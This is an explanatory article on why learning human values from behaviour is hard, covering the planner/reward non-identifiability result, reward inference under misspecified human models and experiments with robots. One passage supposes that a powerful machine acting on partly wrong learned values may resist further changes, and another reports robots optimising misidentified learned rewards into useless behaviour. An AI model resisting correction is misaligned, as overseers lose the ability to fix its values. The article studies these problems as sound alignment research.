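A planner that ignores its reward function sounds contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple theories to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability before the learner receives any data. In a common version, each extra bit of length halves the probability.

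Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy and are also simple. Each describes the diner in a way nobody would accept.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the diner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the diner's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the diner does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
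| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the diner does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything else, and gets it wrong every time |

A machine that modeled the diner with the indifferent planner would have no reason to help. With the greedy planner, it would protect every habit, including the ones the diner regrets. With the anti-greedy planner, it would try to prevent whatever the diner was about to do.

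To see why these pairs are simple, suppose the simplest pair compatible with the diner's behavior takes a million-bit program to specify. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a slightly longer program can output the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. If these additions come to 500 bits, each of the three needs at most 1,000,500 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that in any programming language that can express these steps briefly, the three pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

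They also proved that a reward function and its negative are about equally simple. If a planner and a reward function together match a person's behavior, they still match it when the reward function is negated and the planner flips the sign back before it starts. This change makes the program barely longer. Describing someone as loving cake and pursuing it sensibly is therefore about as simple as describing them as hating cake and acting against their own preferences.

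Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches our judgments about what the diner wants and where they slip up, is more complex than the three in the table. They argue for this informally, but neither proof shows it. They point out that anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

The argument starts from how much detail the reasonable pair has to contain. In the experiment with social security numbers, for instance, the planner has to specify how much the irrelevant digits affect each person's offer for each product. It needs similar figures for every other bias in every other situation.

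They then argue that much of this detail depends on who is judging the behavior and can't be found in the behavior itself. Americans and Indians have explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In one experiment on risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior for a very long time and haven't found one.

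### How strong is the argument?

The weak point is the conjecture. The reasonable pair is surely complex, but so is human behavior. If the brain produces behavior by representing goals and pursuing them imperfectly, the shortest program for someone's behavior might do the same. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the three pairs in the table would be slightly longer. Even a small difference in length can matter a lot. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The proofs therefore don't rule out a simplicity prior that finds the right answer.

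On the other hand, the reasonable pair must specify which actions are mistakes as well as reproduce behavior. Those labels make the description longer unless they follow from the structure of the shortest program. Nobody has shown that they do, and the shortest program for a brain might not divide into one planner and one reward function.

The argument might also seem to prove too much. Someone could describe the universe with no laws of physics and a complete list of events, yet physicists do very well by preferring simple laws. But a physicist who only wants predictions can accept any theory that predicts correctly, however it separates the laws from the starting conditions. A value learner needs the separation itself, because a machine will act on the reward function and try to make up for the planner's mistakes. (The contrast isn't perfect, since physicists also need laws to work out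 what would have happened under other conditions.)

The result about negatives is harder to avoid. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, its negative would be only a few symbols longer. Which of the two is shorter may depend on whether maximizing a reward or minimizing a cost takes fewer symbols in the programming language, which has nothing to do with the diner.

The choice of language is a wider problem, because anyone can invent one in which the reasonable pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic steps, such as searching for the highest reward, have short programs. This requirement is sensible, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A researcher who designed one to favor the right answer would be putting their assumptions about people into it.

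Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function has no effect because each pair in the table has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could divide the complexity however they liked by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two also remain, but only if the planner can read the reward function's code.

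A more promising approach is to restrict planners by competence, for example by requiring them to do fairly well with many different reward functions. This excludes the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward function, and the anti-greedy one, which works against it. The Boltzmann model is a strict version of this approach that fixes the planner completely, so only shaping and redistribution remain. But the approach assumes that people are mostly good at getting what they want, and no record of their behavior can confirm that.

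Even when an AI system always chooses what it expects to score best, and an observer knows what score it is after, its past behavior may not show which option it would favor in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The system's past behavior would look the same whichever treatment its internal model favored for these patients. The observer can only conclude that the system expects the second treatment to score between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Bellot and colleagues also proved that behavior alone can't reveal whether such a system believes its decisions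 are fair or harmful.

### Looking inside the head

Evidence about how a person thinks might separate values from errors when behavior alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

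If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below half. But this only works if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and the parts of a brain don't have names. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't, unless we also had a rule for getting beliefs, preferences and biases out of it.

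If we ask Alice what she wants, her answer is also part of her behavior, so the theorem covers it too. The indifferent planner can produce the sentence "I wanted the money" just as it can produce a call. Her answer is evidence of her values only if we assume that she is usually honest and knows what she wants. That assumption seems reasonable for most people most of the time, and it rules out a great many pairs.

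### What people assume about each other

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. If a colleague runs for a bus and misses it, everyone at the stop concludes that the colleague wanted to catch it. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they couldn't have learned from observing behavior alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational.

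People's agreement is good evidence that they share such assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, because people could all misread someone in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence about cultural differences also suggests that people only partly share these assumptions.

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples of such assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern how to settle conflicts within one person, for example that moral values matter more than tastes, or that people would want to lose their unconscious prejudices. Still others concern how to extend someone's preferences to situations they have never faced.

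In the later paper, Gorman and Armstrong say that values and irrationalities together are strictly more complex than behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann had only conjectured in the earlier one. They support this with an inequality about entropy, here a measure of the learner's uncertainty. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so if several pairs fit the same policy, the learner is more uncertain about the pair than about the policy. The inequality is correct, but it shows only that knowing someone's behavior leaves something unknown. It doesn't show how a preference for simplicity would rank the pairs that remain.

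Their practical conclusion, that a machine can't learn values from unlabeled behavior alone, doesn't depend on it. At least some of the data needs labels, such as a note that a certain purchase was a mistake, and these labels are normative assumptions. Programmers may add them without realizing it when they correct "obvious errors" in a dataset.

Gorman and Armstrong think that a complete list of these assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some, see what the machine learns from people's behavior, and then revise them. Until the programmers finish, the machine will act on values that are partly wrong, and if it is powerful enough, it may resist further changes. The programmers will also have to judge whether each version has interpreted people's behavior correctly, which requires normative assumptions of their own.

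## How large an error can a slightly wrong behavioral model cause?

No behavioral model of people will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model always leads to nearly right values. Two groups of researchers have studied this question. One found that the error in the learned rewards usually stays in proportion to the error in the model. The other proved that a tiny error in some parts of the model can leave the learned rewards badly wrong.

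### Measuring how wrong a model is

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in a behavioral model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behavior. For a person with given values, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its predicted probability, averaged over what the person actually does. It is zero when the model is right and grows as the predictions get worse.

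Suppose cake is worth 1 more than salad to a diner, but a slight temptation makes the diner act as if the gap were 1.2. The diner takes cake 77% of the time. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts 73% for someone with these values, and the divergence is about 0.004. A second diner prefers salad by 1, but a temptation worth 2 leads them to take cake 73% of the time. The model predicts 27% for this diner, and the divergence is 0.46.

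Nobody can calculate these numbers from a record of lunches alone, because the calculation requires the diner's true values. A researcher who ignores temptation will infer a gap of 1.2 for the first diner and 1 for the second, and both fits will be perfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes more generally that any policy that gives every action some chance fits the maximum-entropy model under some reward function. A wrong model therefore still produces a definite reward function, which may not be the person's own.

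### A bad case and a guarantee

Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that a slightly wrong behavioral model can cause a large error in the values a system learns. It covers actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward parameters (the numbers that define the reward function) is more than half the largest error possible. Each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unusual demonstrations.

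Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The learner sees a single choice, 1, and concludes that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny range around 1. If the range is narrow enough, the person hardly ever picks from it, so on average their behavior barely differs from the learner's model of it. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's error has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happened to record.

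Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, the fit falls off more and more steeply as the parameters move away from the values that best explain a choice, and c is the minimum rate at which it steepens. In everyday terms, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla.

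With plenty of data, the guarantee follows from two bounds on how much better the learner's model fits at its best estimate than at the person's true values. The improvement is at most the divergence, because the model at the true values fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the divergence, and the best estimate can't fit better than a perfect model. If the estimate and the true values are a distance d apart, log-concavity means that the improvement is also at least (c/2) × d². So d² is at most (2/c) × the divergence.

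In the cake example, c is about 0.105 if the learner considers only gaps between −2 and 2, so 2/c is about 19. For the slightly tempted diner, the learner can be off by at most 0.26, and it is actually off by 0.2. The second diner's temptation is strong enough to be a large error in the model, so the learner can be off by almost 3, and its actual error of 2 is enough to reverse the preference.

The assumption can fail even in simple settings. On one three-by-three board, moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. A learner that sees someone move up can't tell whether the parameter is low or high. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee where the assumption fails could get a disastrous result without knowing it.

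They also worked out what the guarantee means for particular biases. If the person and the model differ only in their discount factors, then

average divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference between the discount factors / ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ)).

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ of 0.95 and a true γ of 0.90, the limit is 40. For comparison, the divergence is 0.69 when someone always takes cake and the model predicts an even split. The limit shrinks in proportion to the error in γ, but for patient people it is too loose to guarantee much.

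### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues measured the size of these errors in experiments. The simplest used gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated demonstrator moves one square at a time. The demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which it picked from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

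The researchers gave the demonstrator a bias and gradually strengthened it. Under an "illusion of control", the demonstrator underestimated how often moves went wrong, so it took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. Under myopia, it discounted the future more heavily than the learner assumed, so it settled for the waypoint. On all three boards, the error in the goal's value grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same misjudgment of the odds caused a larger error on one board than on the others, but it also caused a larger divergence there.

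The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much sideways acceleration their engines gave, and others had trained for only part of the usual time. Both biases produced the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten people's pooled play and treated this network as the true human policy. They started with a learner that assumed near-optimal piloting, then moved its behavioral model toward the human one in steps. As the model improved, so did the estimate of the pad's position, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

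These results are encouraging, but in every experiment the learner had only one unknown number to infer, within known limits. The human experiment also ended with a learner that had the exact policy that produced the data, which nobody has for real people.

### Which errors leave the ranking intact?

In 2023, Skalse and Abate instead asked how a person's behavior can differ from the assumed model without the learner going wrong. They call a model robust to a certain kind of person if every reward function the learner could settle on is close enough to that person's own. At first they counted two reward functions as close enough only if both rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, if both agree on which policies are best.

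By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, because that error only rescales the rewards and doesn't change the ranking. The causal-entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong entropy weight, and the optimality model isn't robust to any error.

The Boltzmann model does much better by the looser standard. The learner identifies the best policies correctly for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. This condition allows for many kinds of mistakes, but it excludes the diner who prefers salad and usually gives in to cake. It also excludes the causal-entropy diner, who favors the longer menu even though the food is no better.

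Neither standard allows a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model (the assumed probabilities of where each action leads). In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly right discount factor would still give a similar ranking of policies, but they couldn't check this with a standard that only distinguished right from wrong. They needed a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

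### The STARC distance

Hong and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) used a measure called the STARC distance instead. They point out that Euclidean distance can be large when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and tiny when they rank them in opposite orders.

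To compute the distance between two reward functions, they first replace each with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by shifting reward between the possible results of an action. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between them. For a diner who faces the same three dishes every day, the replacement and scaling amount to subtracting the average reward and rescaling. The table compares a diner who values cake at 2, salad at 1 and soup at 0 with four others.

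| Other diner's values (cake, salad, soup) | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

The first of these diners has the same tastes on a larger scale, yet is by far the most distant on the Euclidean measure. A STARC distance of 0.5 is a serious error, equal to the distance between these values and those of someone who swaps the two favorite dishes, or who doesn't care what they eat.

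The STARC distance also gives an upper bound on the harm a machine can do. If the machine switches to a policy that scores better on the learned rewards, the person's loss is at most a constant times the distance, with the loss measured as a share of the gap between their best and worst possible outcomes. If the distance is large, some such switch would make the person much worse off. Any other measure with both properties differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

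Skalse and Abate used this measure to define degrees of robustness. A model is ε-robust to a certain kind of person if the reward function learned from that person's behavior is always within ε of the true one. The learned reward function must also be within ε of the true one when the model is exactly right, and the person must never behave in a way that is impossible under the model.

Skalse and Abate then proved that no continuous behavioral model, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, is robust to arbitrary small changes in behavior. A diner who values cake 0.01 more than salad chooses cake 50.25% of the time, while one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Their reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1, but their behavior differs by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying by itself, since few people's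 rewards will be so close to zero. Excluding small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, though, because a large potential can make any reward function large without affecting behavior. Still, these diners barely care which dish they get, so a mistake does them little harm in absolute terms.

### Why a wrong discount factor can do so much damage

Their results on the discount factor are harder to dismiss. Potential shaping stops canceling out when a machine plans with a different discount factor from the learner's, and the same thing happens when the learner is wrong about the person's. If the learner assumes γ₁ but the person discounts at γ₂, the shaping that the learner can't detect is

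γ₁ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) = [γ₂ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)] + (γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(next state).

The part in brackets has no effect on what this person wants to do, but the rest is a real bonus or penalty for entering each state.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between going somewhere directly and going through another place first. For example, a diner might walk straight to the counter or go through a hallway. If the hallway has a potential of 1,000 and everywhere else has a potential of 0, then with γ₁ = 0.95, shaping adds 950 to the reward for entering the hallway and subtracts 1,000 one step later, when the diner leaves it.

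| Discount factor | Potential of the hallway | Gain on entering | Loss on leaving, discounted | Net effect of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 50 |
| 0.949 | 1,000 | 950 | 949 | 1 |
| 0.949 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 47,450 | 50 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour makes no difference, but to someone who discounts at 0.90 it is worth 50. Getting the discount factor nearly right doesn't help, because a larger potential restores the detour's bonus. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is wrong at all, no guarantee tighter than a STARC distance of 0.5 is possible. This holds for all three standard behavioral models in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

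The size of the problem depends on how well researchers know people's discount factors. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates vary widely, and that IRL researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

The same limit applies to errors in the transition model. In one example, a character walks on a slippery floor. When it tries to step right, it slides straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. One reward function might give it 1 for any rightward slide. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 per attempt, so the character steps right under either. A learner that assumes every step goes straight will infer that the character likes going straight right, even if the character has the second reward function and dislikes it.

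### Why the two groups disagree

The theorems are consistent with each other. Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires the fit to get worse as the learner moves away from its best estimate in any direction. If any reward function is allowed, adding a potential doesn't change the fit, so c is zero and the guarantee puts no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that only one set of parameters fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real applications, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds.

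The outcome therefore depends on how the researcher restricts the reward function. In the cafeteria, a learner that assumes walking has no reward cannot add a potential to the counters. If the diner discounts at 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.95, the learner infers that cake is worth 0.95 more than salad instead of 1 more, an error of about 5%. Skalse and Abate themselves observed in 2023 that a wrong discount factor can even be harmless if only a single transition has any reward, because it then doesn't affect which policies are best.

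Restricting the reward function doesn't always keep the error small. Suppose the same person finds a snack now, worth 1, exactly as good as a meal 20 steps away. If their discount factor is 0.90, the meal must be worth 8.2, but a learner that assumes 0.95 will infer 2.8. Offered this meal or a treat worth 5, both available immediately, the learner would wrongly pick the treat. The error comes from compounding a small mistake over 20 steps, not from a strange potential. Compounding is also why Hong and colleagues' limit is so loose for patient people. A restriction helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it.

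The two groups also count different things as errors. A learner that uses β = 2 when the truth is 1 halves every reward, which Hong and colleagues would count as an error in the parameters but the STARC distance counts as no error. If a diner is nearly indifferent between two dishes, getting the preference backwards is a tiny error in the parameters but gives the largest possible STARC distance. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments, small disagreements between reward functions cause large differences in performance. They measured parameters because, without knowing where a machine will act, they couldn't put a limit on how badly it would perform.

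Finally, Hong and colleagues' guarantee is about the average over many possible datasets, while Skalse and Abate look for the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model isn't robust, even if the learner would do well with almost every other pair. Skalse and Abate suggest that their framework could also cover likely cases. If people's reward functions are probably simple, and the learner prefers simple ones, the model only has to be robust for simple reward functions. But they haven't shown that the standard models pass this weaker test.

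For a learner with a few well-chosen parameters, Hong and colleagues' results are probably the better guide. A large network that can score every state separately is closer to the case Skalse and Abate describe. Training such a network won't select at random among reward functions that fit the data equally well, but designers can't count on it to avoid the bad ones unless they know which ones it favors.

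### Hyperbolic discounting and imperfect experts

A constant discount factor may be the wrong way to describe people. Behavioral research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, for example by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k × the delay. With k = 1 per day, someone prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow, because the $15 is discounted to $7.50. But the same person prefers $15 in eleven days to $10 in ten days, because the discounted values are $1.25 and $0.91. A person with a constant discount factor would make the same choice both times.

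*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that when people discount non-exponentially, IRL generally can't learn enough about their reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. For Boltzmann-rational people with a constant discount factor, the right model at least gives the right ranking of policies in the original environment.

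Newer results on restricted reward functions are more encouraging. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers learning from human comparisons when the learner can't see the full state and has to estimate it with an imperfect model of the environment. The resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error in those estimates, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the bias means cutting the error to about a quarter. The proof relies on a curvature condition much like Hong and colleagues'.

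In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner infers only the weights. They allow the expert to be slightly mistaken about the goal, or to choose more or less randomly than the learner assumes, as long as one nearby set of weights explains the expert's behavior in every environment.

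Under these conditions, the expert's imperfection adds an error at most proportional to what the expert loses by acting imperfectly. If only the assumed randomness is wrong, this loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so its upper bound is four times as large for a 20% mismatch as for a 10% one. More demonstrations don't remove the added error. The evidence for this result is the proof, since the main experiments only used demonstrators who fit the assumed model exactly.

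This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β does no harm, because they consider only how the learned rewards rank policies, and a wrong scale doesn't affect the ranking. In Villin and colleagues' setting, the learned rewards also determine how randomly the machine acts, so a wrong scale affects its performance.

The condition that one set of weights must explain all of a person's behavior also excludes many impatient people. Villin and colleagues' tasks last a fixed number of steps, and rewards don't shrink with delay. A learner built on this assumption will infer that someone who discounts the future values a meal less the farther away it is, so the weights that explain their behavior in a small cafeteria won't explain it in a large one.

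## What if the learner is wrong about the features, options or information people had?

A learner with the right noise level and discount factor can still infer the wrong values if the researcher is wrong about the features people care about, the options they had or what they knew when they chose.

### A missing feature

Suppose a diner likes large portions and dislikes paying for them. Each extra unit of portion size adds 1 to the value of a lunch, and each extra unit of price takes away 2. The researcher records portion sizes but not prices, and in this cafeteria each extra unit of size raises the price by 0.8. The value of a lunch therefore changes by

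1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6

for each extra unit of size. A learner that knows only about size gives it a weight of −0.6 and infers that the diner dislikes large portions. The effect of price has shifted onto size and reversed its sign.

With β = 1, the diner picks the larger of two lunches one unit apart in size 35% of the time, as the learner predicts. As long as prices follow sizes this closely, no amount of data from this cafeteria would be enough to detect the error. If lunch becomes free, the diner picks the larger one 73% of the time, while the learner still predicts 35%. That mismatch would show that something is wrong, but by then a machine that orders the diner's lunches may have been choosing small ones needlessly.

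### Detecting a gap in the list

If no listed feature explains what someone does, their behavior looks random to the learner. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used this as a warning sign. Its learner inferred β together with the feature weights, instead of fixing β in advance. If β came out low for every possible set of weights, the list was probably missing a feature.

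Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner's list had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the learner to the right feature with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the list didn't cover, the learner favored the lowest values of β and didn't favor any particular weights.

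The warning sometimes failed when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, so the learner inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Other people took a more direct path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations did produce the warning, a low β. The data could therefore reveal the missing feature only if some demonstrations distinguished its effect from those of the listed features.

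A feature on the learner's list can still differ from what people have in mind. The learner added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path by that measure dropped straight to the table and then ran along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. One demonstration like this gave the learner only an uncertain estimate of what the person wanted, but all 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right feature.

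In a second study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. The robot estimated β by comparing each push with the gentlest one that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. For example, a mostly sideways push is a poor way to lower a cup, so the person was probably correcting something else. This method led to significantly lower regret than a fixed β when people corrected something that wasn't on the list, such as the cup's tilt, and did about as well when they corrected a listed feature. The robot still couldn't learn to keep the cup upright, but it was less likely to learn something false about the table.

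This is an early result from robots that considered very few features. Bobu and colleagues warn that the check gets weaker as the number of features grows, because some combination of them will explain almost any single demonstration.

### Learning the wrong feature

A neural network can build its own features from its inputs, so the researcher doesn't have to list them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether such networks learn the right ones. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behavior. A program made the comparisons using the true reward function, so there were no human errors. They then trained one robot on each learned reward function and another on the true one.

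| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because the network had learned to reward fast movement, which was slightly more common in the high-reward training examples. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in most examples. The network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction, so it gave a higher score to a spoon that ended up behind the patient's head than to one that delivered the food.

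These networks could observe everything that mattered. In a separate test of the feeding task, the researchers hid the food from the reward model, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the hidden information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

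Testing the reward models on more comparisons of the same kind didn't reveal the problem, because the misleading correlations held there too. Some models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad behavior. The researchers saw the errors when they watched the trained robots. The networks in these experiments had only two hidden layers, and today's reward models are much larger. But a larger network trained on the same comparisons would still lack information about spoons behind people's heads.

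A reward model can miss a feature if it scores only the current observation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* points out that such a model can't distinguish situations that look alike but have different histories. For example, a closed lunchbox looks the same before and after someone eats the lunch.

A theorem in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes data that would help. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes training on a reward model.) Suppose several environments differ only in features that don't affect the reward, and the relevant features affect it the same way everywhere. Under some further conditions, a learner can then recover the information in the relevant features, though perhaps in a different form. For the feeding robot, such data might include examples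 of the robot approaching the mouth from every side. The researcher still has to know, or assume, that the environments differ only in irrelevant ways.

### Indifference or inattention?

Demonstrations may also give little information about a feature that is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Either they don't care about the laptop, or they care but couldn't attend to everything at once.

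To represent this, Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attends to it:

probability of a path ∝ exp(sum over features of β for that feature × its weight × its value on the path).

As with a single β, doubling a feature's weight and halving its β changes no prediction. More demonstrations therefore can't distinguish indifference to a feature (a low weight) from inattention to it (a low β) if the pattern of attention stays the same.

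Demonstrations can still show which features are in doubt. A feature's value stays similar across demonstrations if people care about it and varies widely if they don't. Merker and colleagues judged how much variation was normal by simulating demonstrators who did or didn't care about each feature. They also used a language model to pick features a typical person would care about. This selection is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it doesn't come from the demonstrations.

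The robot can settle the remaining doubt by asking. In a study with 12 people, the robot named the neglected feature before requesting more demonstrations. This raised the quality of the learned behavior by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas additional demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The effect is small. Participants already knew that all four features mattered, so the study shows that a reminder helps inattentive people, but it didn't include anyone who was indifferent to a feature.

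*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) changes the robot's initial estimate of what people want, before it asks them any questions. The method keeps evidence about features that people demonstrated well and discards evidence about features they neglected. In simulations, it did 13.0% better than a standard method after five questions. Much of the gain seems to come from no longer mistaking neglect for indifference. However, if the method is wrong about which features people neglected, it will keep or discard the wrong evidence.

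### Options that people never considered

A shopper buys a pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without seeing a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), which studies what happens when a learner is wrong about the choice set, the options a person considered.

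Suppose the cheap pack is worth 1 more to the shopper, who buys it 73% of the time when they see both packs. If they notice it on only one trip in five, they buy it on about 15% of trips. With β = 1, a learner that assumes they always see both packs infers that the expensive one is worth about 1.8 more. That estimate fits the purchases perfectly, so a researcher needs other evidence to find the error, such as where the shopper looked or what they buy when the cheap pack is at eye level.

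*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a similar problem with actions. If a learner wrongly assumes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it. The paper also gives the example of a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex. Software that labels the actions in a video of the fight might count the blow as a choice, and the learner would then treat it as evidence of the pilot's values.

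Freedman and colleagues tested five classes of error in the assumed choice set, using simulated demonstrators who crossed gridworlds containing lava and a goal. Each class had 24 pairs of real and assumed choice sets. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the real choice set, so a negative number means the error happened to help.

| Class | Assumed choice set | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
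|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. A person whose real options are all bad might choose a long path because it crosses slightly less lava than the alternative. If the robot thinks every other path they could have taken was shorter and safer, their choice looks like the worst one, and the robot infers that they want long paths and lava when they want to avoid both.

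The results for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite. Suppose a person would choose the same path from either of two choice sets, and a robot gets a reward of 10 if it assumes the first set and 7 if it assumes the second. If the first set is the real one, wrongly assuming the second lowers the reward by 3, and if the second is real, wrongly assuming the first raises it by 3. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the person always makes the same choice from both sets and each mix-up is as likely as its reverse. The second condition probably fails for real people. Shoppers often overlook products, but a robot with a store's full inventory will rarely leave one out.

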